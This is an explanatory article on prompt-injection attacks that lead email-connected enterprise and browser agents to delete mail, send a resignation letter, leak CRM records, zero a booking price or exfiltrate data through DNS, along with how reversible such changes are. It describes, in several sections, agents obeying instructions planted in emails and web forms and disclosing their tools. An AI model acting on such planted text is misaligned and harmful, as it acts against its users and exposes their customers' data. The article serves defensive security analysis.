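# Malicious emails that make enterprise AI agents change data, and why irreversible changes raise the stakes

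## How an email can make an agent change company records

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A chatbot can only answer a customer's question with text, but an agent with the right tools can also email the answer, correct the customer's record and start a refund. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems. The mailbox is the most exposed of these because anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes a model do what its author wants instead of what the model's user wants. If the agent can make changes, it may delete a folder or send a payment to the wrong account, and some of those changes are irreversible.

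### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent for accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers. Microsoft's security researchers described a similar set-up in January 2026, in which a finance agent started work on every message sent to an invoice mailbox. It had one tool to create or update records and another to email a confirmation to the sender. The furniture maker's agent has standing instructions from the finance manager to enter each invoice, match it to an order and answer simple questions. It can read mail, edit supplier records, send mail and add payments to the weekly payment run.

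Someone posing as a company's timber supplier emails it an invoice. Below the invoice details, the sender writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to put a new account number on file before the next payment.

An email can reach an agent without anyone at the company opening it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an "event trigger" can start the agent when mail arrives. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger sends the agent a message with details of the event, and the agent's author can include instructions in that message. A stranger's text and the author's instructions may therefore reach the model in the same message. Other agents fetch mail themselves. The model requests unread messages, and the software returns them. Either way, the email's text joins the finance manager's instructions in the model's context, the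 running text from which the model produces its next output.

The model then proposes a step. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Instead, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as "update supplier record" with a supplier number and a new bank account. A program run by the company using the agent carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. This loop repeats until the model stops making tool calls. One turn might enter an invoice. If a malicious email has misled the model, one turn can replace the supplier's account number and the next can send a confirmation, so that Friday's payment run sends the money for a genuine timber order to a thief.

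The important moment for security is when the program makes the edit. It logs in to the supplier database with the company's credentials, and the database checks whether that login may edit supplier records. The login has permission, so the edit goes through. The database has no information about the email that prompted the request. Microsoft's researchers describe the general problem as behaviour "entirely within the agent's allowed permissions", which traditional controls struggle to detect.

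Agents differ in whose credentials they use. As of May 2026, Copilot Studio's event triggers could run only on the login of the "maker", the employee who built the agent, and Microsoft required agents that run unattended to use the same login for their actions. In a security guide, Microsoft (2026) says that running agents on their maker's login risks privilege escalation and bypassing the separation of duties, the accounting rule that stops, for example, the person who edits bank details from also releasing payments. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio announced a preview, from July 30, 2026, in which triggers can run on the end user's credentials instead. That helps when the maker is an administrator and the user is a clerk, but it helps less at the furniture company, where a clerk in accounts payable can presumably edit supplier records too.

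### Instructions and data in one stream

The idea of attacking a model through the content it reads goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model which retrieves web pages, documents or mail can receive instructions from someone who never touches the system, and they called this indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something a user typed into a chatbot to get around its rules. They named email as a delivery route and demonstrated it with a mock email client. The model read a malicious message, looked up the user's address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, whose own email assistants could then pick it up. The message had made the model take a harmful action, not just give a bad answer. Every tool returned prepared content and nothing reached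 a real mailbox, so the demonstration showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In this attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the text from the form separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models may never get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Nothing in that calculation enforces a boundary between the finance manager's request and a stranger's text.

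Developers put tags around each stretch of text to assign it a role, such as user or tool output, and train the model to follow the user and treat tool output as information. The email therefore usually arrives with a label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured whether such labels govern the model's behaviour. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the trace left by the tag itself. Then they took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the tags had determined the result, the probe would have rated the messages as almost 0% user text. Across four models, it rated them 76–88% user text and never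 more than 20% tool output, which shows that the way the text sounded outweighed its label.

The probe's ratings also predicted how the agent behaved. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages in which they had planted a fixed command to upload a secret file, and they varied the framing around the command over 1,000 attempts. The agent complied in 2% of the attempts where the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70% of those where it rated the command most like user text.

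The probes covered open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so these numbers may not hold for larger models.

In a separate test by Ye and colleagues on OpenAI models from 2025, however, a plain fake user command on a web page worked in 0–2% of tries on all but one model, where it worked in 26%. They attribute the low rates to the models recognising familiar attacks rather than actually perceiving where the text came from. If they are right, the timber email would be harder to recognise as an attack, because a request to update bank details looks like ordinary correspondence.

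Researchers disagree about whether the flaw is permanent. *ASIDE* (2025) traces part of it to the model's first layer, where an ordinary model turns each token into the same list of numbers wherever it comes from. The word "delete" therefore starts out the same whether it appears in a manager's instructions or a stranger's email. The paper proposes applying a fixed rotation to the numbers for every data token, so that the model can tell data from instructions from the start. Models built this way scored better on tests of separation. David C expects training and labelling to make attacks harder without ever ruling them out. A company whose agent can edit bank details still needs to know what happens when the model fails to separate the two.

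### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the furniture maker's problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, the program that translates programmers' code, had to record usage statistics in one file of a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also contained the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information, which was lost.

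A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy argued that the compiler acted for both the user and the company but had no way to specify whose authority it meant to use for a particular write. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

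The accounts-payable agent also works for one person, the finance manager, while handling text from someone else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with a human's authority. The agent has permission to read the inbox, but the inbox is also a source of hostile instructions. The agent is more exposed than the compiler in at least one respect, because Tymshare's user had an account on the machine, whereas the thief needs only an email address. The problem may also be harder to fix in the agent. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and would rather limit what the agent can do than rely on making it less confusable.

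### Reads, writes and messages

An attack that makes an agent read company files can leak data. In Microsoft's finance-agent scenario, hidden instructions in a supposed invoice tell the agent to search the company's files for sensitive information and email the results to the attacker. Microsoft's monitoring product blocks the search before it runs. The agent can also update customer records, but the attack in this scenario doesn't use that tool.

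A harmful write changes something outside the model. It might alter an account number, delete a folder or give an outsider access. Unlike a leak, which exposes the company's records but leaves them correct, a harmful write can create a false record that the company keeps acting on, as the payment run does on Friday, with no further effort from the attacker.

Sending a message changes data by putting something in another person's inbox, perhaps a promise in the company's name, and it can also carry stolen data out of the company. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's mail. The task requires only reading, but the developer has picked a plug-in that can also send, and a malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. Actions meant only to read data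 can leak it too. Greshake and colleagues noted that when a model fetches a web address, the address itself can carry data to the attacker's server.

Agents are also getting more tools that let them take actions. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, with action tools making up a growing share.

### What it means to undo a write

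Restoration returns a system to its exact earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for it. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, the person or agent undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Suppose the agent overwrites the timber firm's phone number. It counts as restoration if the database keeps old versions and a clerk puts the right number back before the wrong one reaches any outsider. A log that lets an auditor see the old number but doesn't let the clerk write it back meets only the first requirement.

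Compensation is a second action that offsets the first but leaves traces or costs. If the agent pays an honest supplier twice, the supplier can refund the duplicate, but the ledger still shows both payments and the company goes without the money until the refund arrives. Database researchers made this distinction decades ago. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as undoing effects according to their meaning, without physically restoring the earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) includes the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi caution that having a refund function does not show that a refund takes care of all the consequences.

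An irreversible write is one that nobody can undo or compensate for at acceptable cost with the means available. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses nearly the same test, counting an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. For example, if an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, the competitor knows the prices, and deleting the sent message doesn't change that. For that reason, Waghmare and Sufi, who sort tools into five classes of reversibility, put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in the worst class. The stolen timber payment may also be irreversible because a thief will not send a refund, even though the tool call is the same as for the duplicate payment.

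The undo window is the period after a write during which someone can still reverse it. If the furniture maker's mail system keeps deleted messages for 30 days, a clerk who notices a missing folder on day 40 cannot recover it. An attacker can therefore make a deletion permanent by delaying its discovery until the window closes.

Which records a bad write can change depends on the agent's permissions. A coarse permission gives access to a whole system or account when the task needs only certain operations or records. The accounts-payable agent needs to add invoices, but its login can edit every field of every supplier's record, including the bank account. OWASP lists similar cases, such as a tool that is meant to read a database but has a login that can also update and delete, or a tool for one user's documents that connects through an account with access to everyone's. Tymshare's licence to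 write anywhere in a directory was also a coarse permission.

All this makes two claims plausible but proves neither. The first is that an outsider's email can redirect the writes of agents that companies actually use, not just those of a mock-up. The second is that a bad write does more harm when it can't be undone or when the agent's permissions are coarse. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent might fall for every malicious email and do little damage if it can edit only draft invoices that a clerk can restore. And a company that nobody has attacked can lose its records because an agent with a login that can delete everything misunderstood an ordinary request.

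## Test emails that made browser agents delete mail and resign

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described an attack on its own browser agent in which a single email led to a harmful write. A browser agent operates a web browser by looking at the page, clicking and typing. It needs no special tool for deleting or sending mail, because the webmail page has buttons for both and the user has already logged in. Customers were using these products or about to, so the tests are better evidence about real agents than Greshake and colleagues' mock email client was. However, the companies ran these attacks in their own testing, and neither reported a real victim.

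### An email about "mailbox hygiene"

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers of Claude for Chrome (later renamed Claude in Chrome), an extension that lets its Claude models work in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a successful attack in which an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked the recipient to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene". The email gave security as the reason and included the words "no additional confirmation required". Claude came across it while processing the inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking, "as requested by the security team".

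The email worked because it sounded like a routine notice from an IT department. It also told the agent to skip confirmation, the one step where the user might have noticed.

Anthropic tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added its new mitigations and 11.2% of the time afterwards. Anthropic didn't say what these are percentages of. They probably count repeated attempts, because running each case once couldn't produce 11.2% (13 successes would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%). The tests used deliberate attacks, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary mail would mislead Claude.

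Anthropic listed several defences, and they would have done different things for this inbox:

- Site permissions let the user choose which websites Claude can work on. Someone who wants help with email has to allow the webmail site, however, and the permission then covers the site as a whole. A user who wants only a summary of the inbox therefore also hands over the delete button.
- Anthropic blocked Claude from some categories of site altogether, including financial services. That makes it harder for an attacker to reach a bank account through the browser, but it does nothing for mail.
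- A revised system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before the user's, told it how to treat sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions.
- New classifiers, programs that sort text into harmless and suspicious, looked for typical patterns of planted instructions and for unusual requests for data, even in contexts that seemed legitimate.

With the new mitigations in place, Claude identified the hygiene email as a likely phishing attempt and did not delete the mail. The system prompt and the classifiers seem to be the most likely causes, but Anthropic published only the combined effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

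A confirmation step might have mattered more than any of them. Anthropic ran all these tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude does most things without asking. In the default setting, Claude asks the user before high-risk actions. Anthropic's examples of these are publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data, but not deleting mail, so it is unclear whether the default would have prevented the deletion.

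Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, web addresses or tab titles. The new mitigations cut the success rate on this smaller set from 35.7% to 0%. I would read little into the zero, because attackers can try other kinds, but it does suggest that instructions are comparatively easy to catch when they appear where no honest sender would put them. Malicious requests in the body of an email are harder to catch, because honest senders routinely put requests there.

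The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without complete protection. He acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. His objection is strong because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, or ten versions of it to one person, at almost no cost.

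### A hundred attempts per environment

In the November 2025 follow-up, Anthropic tested that kind of persistence with an automated attacker that tried and combined injection techniques already known to work. The attacker adapted as it went and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The results cover four Claude models, each tested without safeguards, with the older ones, and with improved ones. The percentages are the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one did.

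| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards helped little, lowering the attack success rate by 3.1 percentage points for Sonnet 4 and only 0.4 for Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards cut successful attacks by at least 80% on every model. They used better classifiers to scan all untrusted content entering the model's context, and Anthropic also improved what happens after a classifier flags something. Anthropic had also trained Claude on simulated web pages with planted instructions, rewarding it when it spotted and refused them. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 resisted more attacks than the other three models, but the weakest model with the improved safeguards did much better than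 Opus 4.5 without them.

The 1.4% and August's 11.2% aren't directly comparable, and they don't establish an eightfold fall in risk, because the attacks and the way of counting were both different. The difference between the share of attacks that succeed and the share of environments in which at least one succeeds also matters a great deal for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once about 76% of the time. Anthropic didn't publish the true figure, which could be far lower because attempts are not independent, and an environment that resists one attack will probably resist similar ones. The company wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk", but it judged the improvement large enough to offer the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan. Business customers on the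 Team and Enterprise plans got access in December, along with controls that let an administrator restrict which sites the extension can use.

### The out-of-office reply that became a resignation

OpenAI's test concerned ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, launched in October 2025. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, setting August 9, 2026 as its closing date, and moved its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app, which can also log in to a user's accounts (Stan, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). The attack is therefore not direct evidence about the current product, but the way OpenAI found it is still of interest.

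In the demonstration, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox that contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent opens the email, treats the instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation, and it never writes the out-of-office reply.

A second AI model devised this attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company trained a language model to attack the browser agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Each attack went through several rounds before it counted:

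1. The attacker model wrote a candidate injection, such as the text of an email.
2. It sent the candidate to a simulator, which worked out what the browser agent would do on encountering that text.
3. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker model used the record to revise the text and tried again, often several times, before committing to a final version.

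The record in the third step makes the method powerful because the attacker model can use it to find where the agent began treating the email as suspicious, or where it did half the job and went back to the user's request. A report that the email had failed wouldn't show why. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, and it hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before criminals do.

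OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful tasks are long. To resign on someone's behalf, an agent has to drop its task, write a letter, find the right recipient and press send, and whether the attack worked is clear only at the end. OpenAI reported that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies the company's human testers had missed. A payment fraud could need that many steps if, for instance, the agent had to look up an invoice, change the account number and answer a query from the bank.

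After finding this class of attack, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against it, focusing on the attacks that still succeeded, and released that version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Records of successful attacks can show where to improve the model, the monitoring, or the safety instructions in the model's context. OpenAI's post is good evidence that the attack was possible and that the company responded, but OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

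The company compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considered it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". One reason is that an agent can encounter text written by strangers in many places, including attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forums. Attackers also change their methods when a defence starts working, and training against known attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones.

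OpenAI's advice to users might not have prevented the attack it demonstrated. It recommended specific requests over broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but the user in the demonstration had made a specific request, for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also told users to check confirmation requests carefully, since Atlas's agent was supposed to ask before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email. It didn't explain whether the agent asked before sending the resignation letter. If the agent did ask, the user could have stopped the letter by reading the request, and the attack was less dangerous than it sounds. Otherwise, the attack got past both the model and the approval step. OpenAI's suggestion to keep the agent logged out of sites that the task doesn't require would have worked only for tasks that don't involve email.

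### Getting deleted mail back

In both attacks, the agent was doing an ordinary task for its user when it came across the malicious email. Claude deleted messages from the user's own mailbox, where the mail provider keeps deleted mail for a while, but the Atlas agent sent a resignation letter to someone else.

Anthropic didn't report whether the deleted emails were still in the trash, which determines how serious the attack was. Gmail keeps a deleted message in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, and the user can move it back during that time. Moving it back fully undoes the deletion, unless someone missed a deadline because the message was gone. After 30 days, or as soon as someone clicks "Delete forever", the user can no longer recover it.

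At a company that uses Google's business service, administrators can restore mail for 25 days after its permanent deletion, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. An email that an agent only moves to the trash is therefore recoverable for 55 days. If the agent also empties the trash, the company appears to have only the 25 days, and the employee has to know to ask an administrator. Administrators can't restore some items, including drafts, messages deleted from the spam folder and the labels that an employee used to organise the mail. A company that also pays for Vault, Google's archive, may find older messages there, but it can only export them, not restore them directly to the mailbox.

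Microsoft's business mail service, Exchange Online, deletes messages in stages. A deleted message first goes to the Deleted Items folder. When someone empties that folder, or deletes a message with Shift+Delete, the message moves to a hidden area called Recoverable Items. Users can retrieve it from there for 14 days by default, or up to 30 if an administrator extends the period, according to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*. If someone purges the message from that area too, it goes to a subfolder that users can't open. An administrator can still recover it until the same period ends if single item recovery is on, which is the default according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted data in Exchange Online*. A legal hold on the mailbox stops Exchange from automatically purging the message when the period ends.

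A bulk deletion can shorten these periods. Recoverable Items has a default warning limit of 20 gigabytes, and when a mailbox reaches it, Exchange starts removing the oldest contents before their 14 days are up. An agent that deletes a few hundred emails won't come near the limit, but one that empties a large mailbox, including Deleted Items, might reach it. When someone uses Shift+Delete on a user-created folder, Exchange keeps the messages but not the folder, so an employee may recover several thousand emails but lose years of filing.

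The hygiene attack, as Anthropic described it, was probably reversible. Claude mentioned the deletion in its summary, and a user who read that the same day could have restored the mail from the trash. If the email had also asked Claude to empty the trash, and Claude had done so, a user with a personal Gmail account could not have restored the mail.

Agents that access a mailbox through a programming interface instead of a browser can skip the trash in one step. Gmail has a call that deletes a message immediately and permanently. According to Google's reference page, the operation "cannot be undone", and developers should prefer the call that moves a message to the trash. The deletion call requires permission for the whole mailbox, so an agent with a narrower permission can't use it. Microsoft's equivalent moves the message to the subfolder that users can't open, where it stays until the retention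 period ends. It requires only Mail.ReadWrite, a general permission to read and change mail. If a company grants this permission so that an agent can sort messages into folders, the agent can also move them where the employee can't reach them.

### Getting a sent message back

For the resignation letter, the first remedy is "undo send", which works by briefly delaying the email. Gmail users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, they have no other way to recall the message, according to *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, the University of Michigan's guide for its Gmail users. Microsoft offers a delay of up to 30 seconds for personal Outlook.com accounts, but the user has to switch it on. These delays can help a person who spots a typing error while pressing send, but are of little use to someone who has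 given the job to an agent in order to do something else.

Microsoft's business customers can recall a message in Exchange Online, which then tries for up to 24 hours to delete it from the recipients' mailboxes. By default, it deletes even messages that the recipient has already read, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, although Outlook's dialog box still refers only to unread ones. It can't retrieve copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand.

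If the employee and the chief executive both used Exchange at the same company, the employee could probably have removed the resignation from the chief executive's inbox. By Waghmare and Sufi's definition, that would not have been restoration if the chief executive had already read it. The employee would also have needed to explain the letter, which is compensation. That would presumably have been easy, because most employers would accept that a strange letter was a mistake. A message that accepts a customer's terms might be much harder to take back.

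Until recently, recall worked only on messages sent within a single organisation. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would extend the feature to messages between organisations that use Microsoft 365, starting in mid-August. According to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), the extended feature is off by default, and a recall works only if the recipient's organisation has turned it on and added the sender's organisation to its list of trusted organisations. This could help a company whose agent sends a draft contract to the wrong partner, if the two companies have arranged this in advance.

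Cross-tenant message recall won't help against an attacker who steals data by email. OpenAI's post includes a hypothetical attack in which an email persuades the agent to forward the user's tax documents to the attacker. The attacker controls the receiving mailbox and has no reason to let the victim delete anything from it. The feature also doesn't work with other mail services. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) offers no remedy for a confidential message sent to a Gmail or Proton address without protection such as encryption.

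## A customer service agent that answered anyone who emailed it

When Anthropic and OpenAI attacked their own products, a user had at least started the task. In early 2025, researchers at Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, tested an agent that ran without any user. They had built it in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and connected it to Salesforce, a customer relationship management (CRM) system where companies keep records of their customers, contacts and deals. The researchers started with only the agent's email address and, over four emails, obtained customer records in their own inbox.

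### A copy of McKinsey's agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how it worked. Clients sent requests to a dedicated inbox. The agent read each one, looked at the client's earlier engagements, identified the most suitable consultant and emailed that consultant a summary with the relevant background. No employee took part until the consultant opened the summary.

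Zenity built a simplified copy of McKinsey's agent rather than attacking McKinsey itself. The copy started work whenever an email arrived in its inbox, whoever had sent it. It had a spreadsheet showing which representative looked after each customer, a tool called "get records" that fetched data from Salesforce, and a tool that sent email. Only the email tool could perform a write action, so the agent couldn't edit or delete anything in Salesforce.

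Each tool had a legitimate purpose, but together the tools gave the agent more access than its job required. To route a request, the agent had to read the records of the customer who had written and send a message to a colleague. It could also read other customers' records and send messages to anyone.

### Four emails

Someone who has just found the agent's address doesn't know what the agent can do, so the researchers first tried to find out. They wrote their first email as if some of the agent's own instructions had ended up in it by mistake. These fake instructions told the agent to list its knowledge sources in its next email and send that email to the attacker. The agent did so, revealing the name of the spreadsheet.

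The agent already sent an email after every request, so the attacker didn't have to get it to take an unusual action. The attack only changed the recipient and the contents.

The attacker sent a second, nearly identical email to ask what tools the agent had. The agent replied with the names of its tools for sending email and getting records, and of an internal tool that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge sources. The attacker could now refer to files and tools by name.

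Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the other two emails. One told the agent to put the contents of the spreadsheet in its reply, and the agent sent back the whole file. The copy's spreadsheet had only about ten rows, but Zenity puts the limit at about 100 rows per email. The last email told the agent how to use "get records" to fetch customer data and where to send the result. According to a repost of the article by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, it asked for records of the type "Account", where Salesforce keeps details of customer companies. The agent replied with dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in one message.

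Zenity calls this the exfiltration of the "entire CRM". That claim goes beyond what the demonstration showed, though an attacker could presumably have kept requesting more batches.

The attack read data from Salesforce but changed nothing there. The write was the email the agent sent, which was irreversible because no recall feature can remove it from an attacker's mailbox.

### Microsoft's fix and the doubts about the copy

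Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix on April 24. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000, but didn't explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added classifiers that filter out suspicious text before the agent reads it. The original emails stopped working. Zenity expected other wordings to get through, since an attacker can change the phrasing, tone, language or apparent subject, but it didn't publish an example that worked.

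Companies that sell security products have a reason to make attacks look alarming. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* expresses an instinctive suspicion of their reports because so many are overhyped, but it takes this one seriously because Microsoft did.

Microsoft's response is good evidence that the flaw in Copilot Studio was real, but much weaker evidence about McKinsey's agent. Zenity worked from a promotional video, used one Salesforce connection in place of McKinsey's several databases, and wrote its own instructions for the agent. Zenity also states that McKinsey let any email start the agent, but a video may not show every restriction on a working system. McKinsey might have limited who could receive the agent's messages, which alone would have stopped all four emails from producing a reply to the attacker. Zenity reported no theft of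 McKinsey's data.

The number of other companies with a similar set-up matters more than whether McKinsey had one. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Zenity identified more than 3,000 deployed Copilot Studio agents at risk of revealing their internal tools, the same weakness the second email exploited. The count doesn't show how many of those agents could also read customer data and send it to a stranger, the abilities that made the fourth email harmful.

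A company might also not notice such an attack, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. Microsoft 365 keeps records of interactions with Copilot, but an administrator would have to find the one entry in which an agent sent 500 customer records to an outsider among all the entries for routine work.

### A holiday for nothing

In December 2025 the security company Tenable got a Copilot Studio agent to change a business record. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes the travel-booking agent its researchers built for the test. The reservations, with invented customers and card numbers, were in a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company. Customers could book a trip, ask for a summary, and change details such as their dates or the number of guests. The researchers typed their requests into the agent's chat rather than emailing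 them.

The agent at first refused to list its tools, but it listed them when the researchers presented the question as instructions. They then asked, without any trick, for reservations 23 to 25. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches a single reservation, expecting this to limit each customer to one. The agent called the tool three times and returned all three reservations, including credit card details. The tool didn't check how often the agent called it or whose reservation it was fetching.

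Then the researchers told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. Tenable had given it an "update item" tool so that customers could change their travel plans, but the tool also had permission to edit the price field. The agent's restrictive instructions didn't prevent the change.

Zenity showed that a stranger's email could control an agent's tools, but its agent couldn't edit records. In Tenable's demonstration, an agent made a damaging edit to a record at the request of the person chatting with it. An agent with both an email trigger and an update tool could let a stranger's email cause that kind of damage, although neither test measured how often such an attack would work.

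The zero price would be easy to correct if someone noticed it before the customer travelled. SharePoint can keep earlier versions of an item, and if the company had this switched on, an employee could restore the old price. After the trip, the company could only send a bill, which the customer might refuse to pay.

### Why one email can reach every record

Agents usually reach other systems through connectors, ready-made links that handle the login and exchange data. Someone signs in when setting up the connector, which then uses that login's permissions every time the agent calls it. In an unattended Copilot Studio agent, the login belongs to the person who built the agent, so Salesforce checks that person's permissions instead of the email sender's, just as the furniture maker's supplier database did.

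What the agent can do next depends on how the company has divided up its permissions. If a login can read the table of customer accounts, it can usually read every row. A tool such as "get records" takes the type of record and any conditions as arguments, which the model can fill in after reading the email. The model might request one customer's records in response to an honest email, but a malicious email can lead it to request every customer's. The same permission allows both queries, so only the model's judgement about the email protects the other customers.

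Access to a whole user account causes the same problem with files. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a dishonest employee adds instructions to a shared document they are allowed to edit. An agent reads the document and searches for a file of transactions that the connector can open but the employee can't. This lets the employee use the connector's access without logging in as anyone else.

Criminals have also abused inherited permissions without using AI agents. Microsoft describes thieves who tricked employees by phone into authorising an app, or who broke in through software that companies had already connected to Salesforce. They then used the connection's privileges to query customer records. These thieves first had to deceive an employee or compromise a supplier, whereas Zenity's researchers only had to send an email.

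Some products tie access to the sender instead. According to *Use email agentic workflow*, documentation for ServiceNow's business software platform, an action started by an email runs with the sender's permissions, and unknown senders get a limited guest role. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers to verify the customer's identity and limit the action to that customer's data. Under either rule, Zenity's fourth email should have returned one customer's records at most.

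### Web forms, and a confirmation before sending

Microsoft's 2025 fix didn't end this kind of attack on Copilot Studio. In April 2026 the security company Capsule published two findings, ShareLeak and PipeLeak. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), ShareLeak let attackers make a connected Copilot Studio agent email them customer data by entering text in a SharePoint form. PipeLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Many companies have a public web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a "lead". An attacker could write instructions in the form, and the agent would treat them as genuine and email out data about other leads.

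The attacker's text came in through a form in both cases, not by email, but the data left by email, as in Zenity's demonstration.

Microsoft gave ShareLeak an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Claw Times, Capsule considered this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the catalogue entry, dates from January 22. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, meaning that the flaw exposes data but doesn't let anyone alter it. The scoring system doesn't score the outgoing email separately, so a company that looks only at the score might conclude that its agent only read data, when sending the email did the damage.

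Salesforce said it had fixed the PipeLeak scenario and had made human confirmation the default for actions that send email, Claw Times reports. Requiring approval at this step is sensible, because a query that retrieves too many records does little harm while the results stay inside the company. But an agent that answers customers overnight now has to wait until someone arrives in the morning to approve its replies. That person also has to check the recipient and contents of each email, even after approving dozens that day.

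However, the confirmation step covers only email. In September 2026 Zenity disclosed another attack on Agentforce, SalesBleed, which also began with text in a public lead form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the agent queried company names and deal sizes and leaked them through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Roughly speaking, the stolen data is part of the address being looked up, so it reaches the attacker's server without an email that would need confirmation. Salesforce had a separate safeguard against leaks through links, but the attack evaded it until Salesforce closed the gap on August 18. Zenity's payload targeted only a few fields, but it could have targeted anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts.

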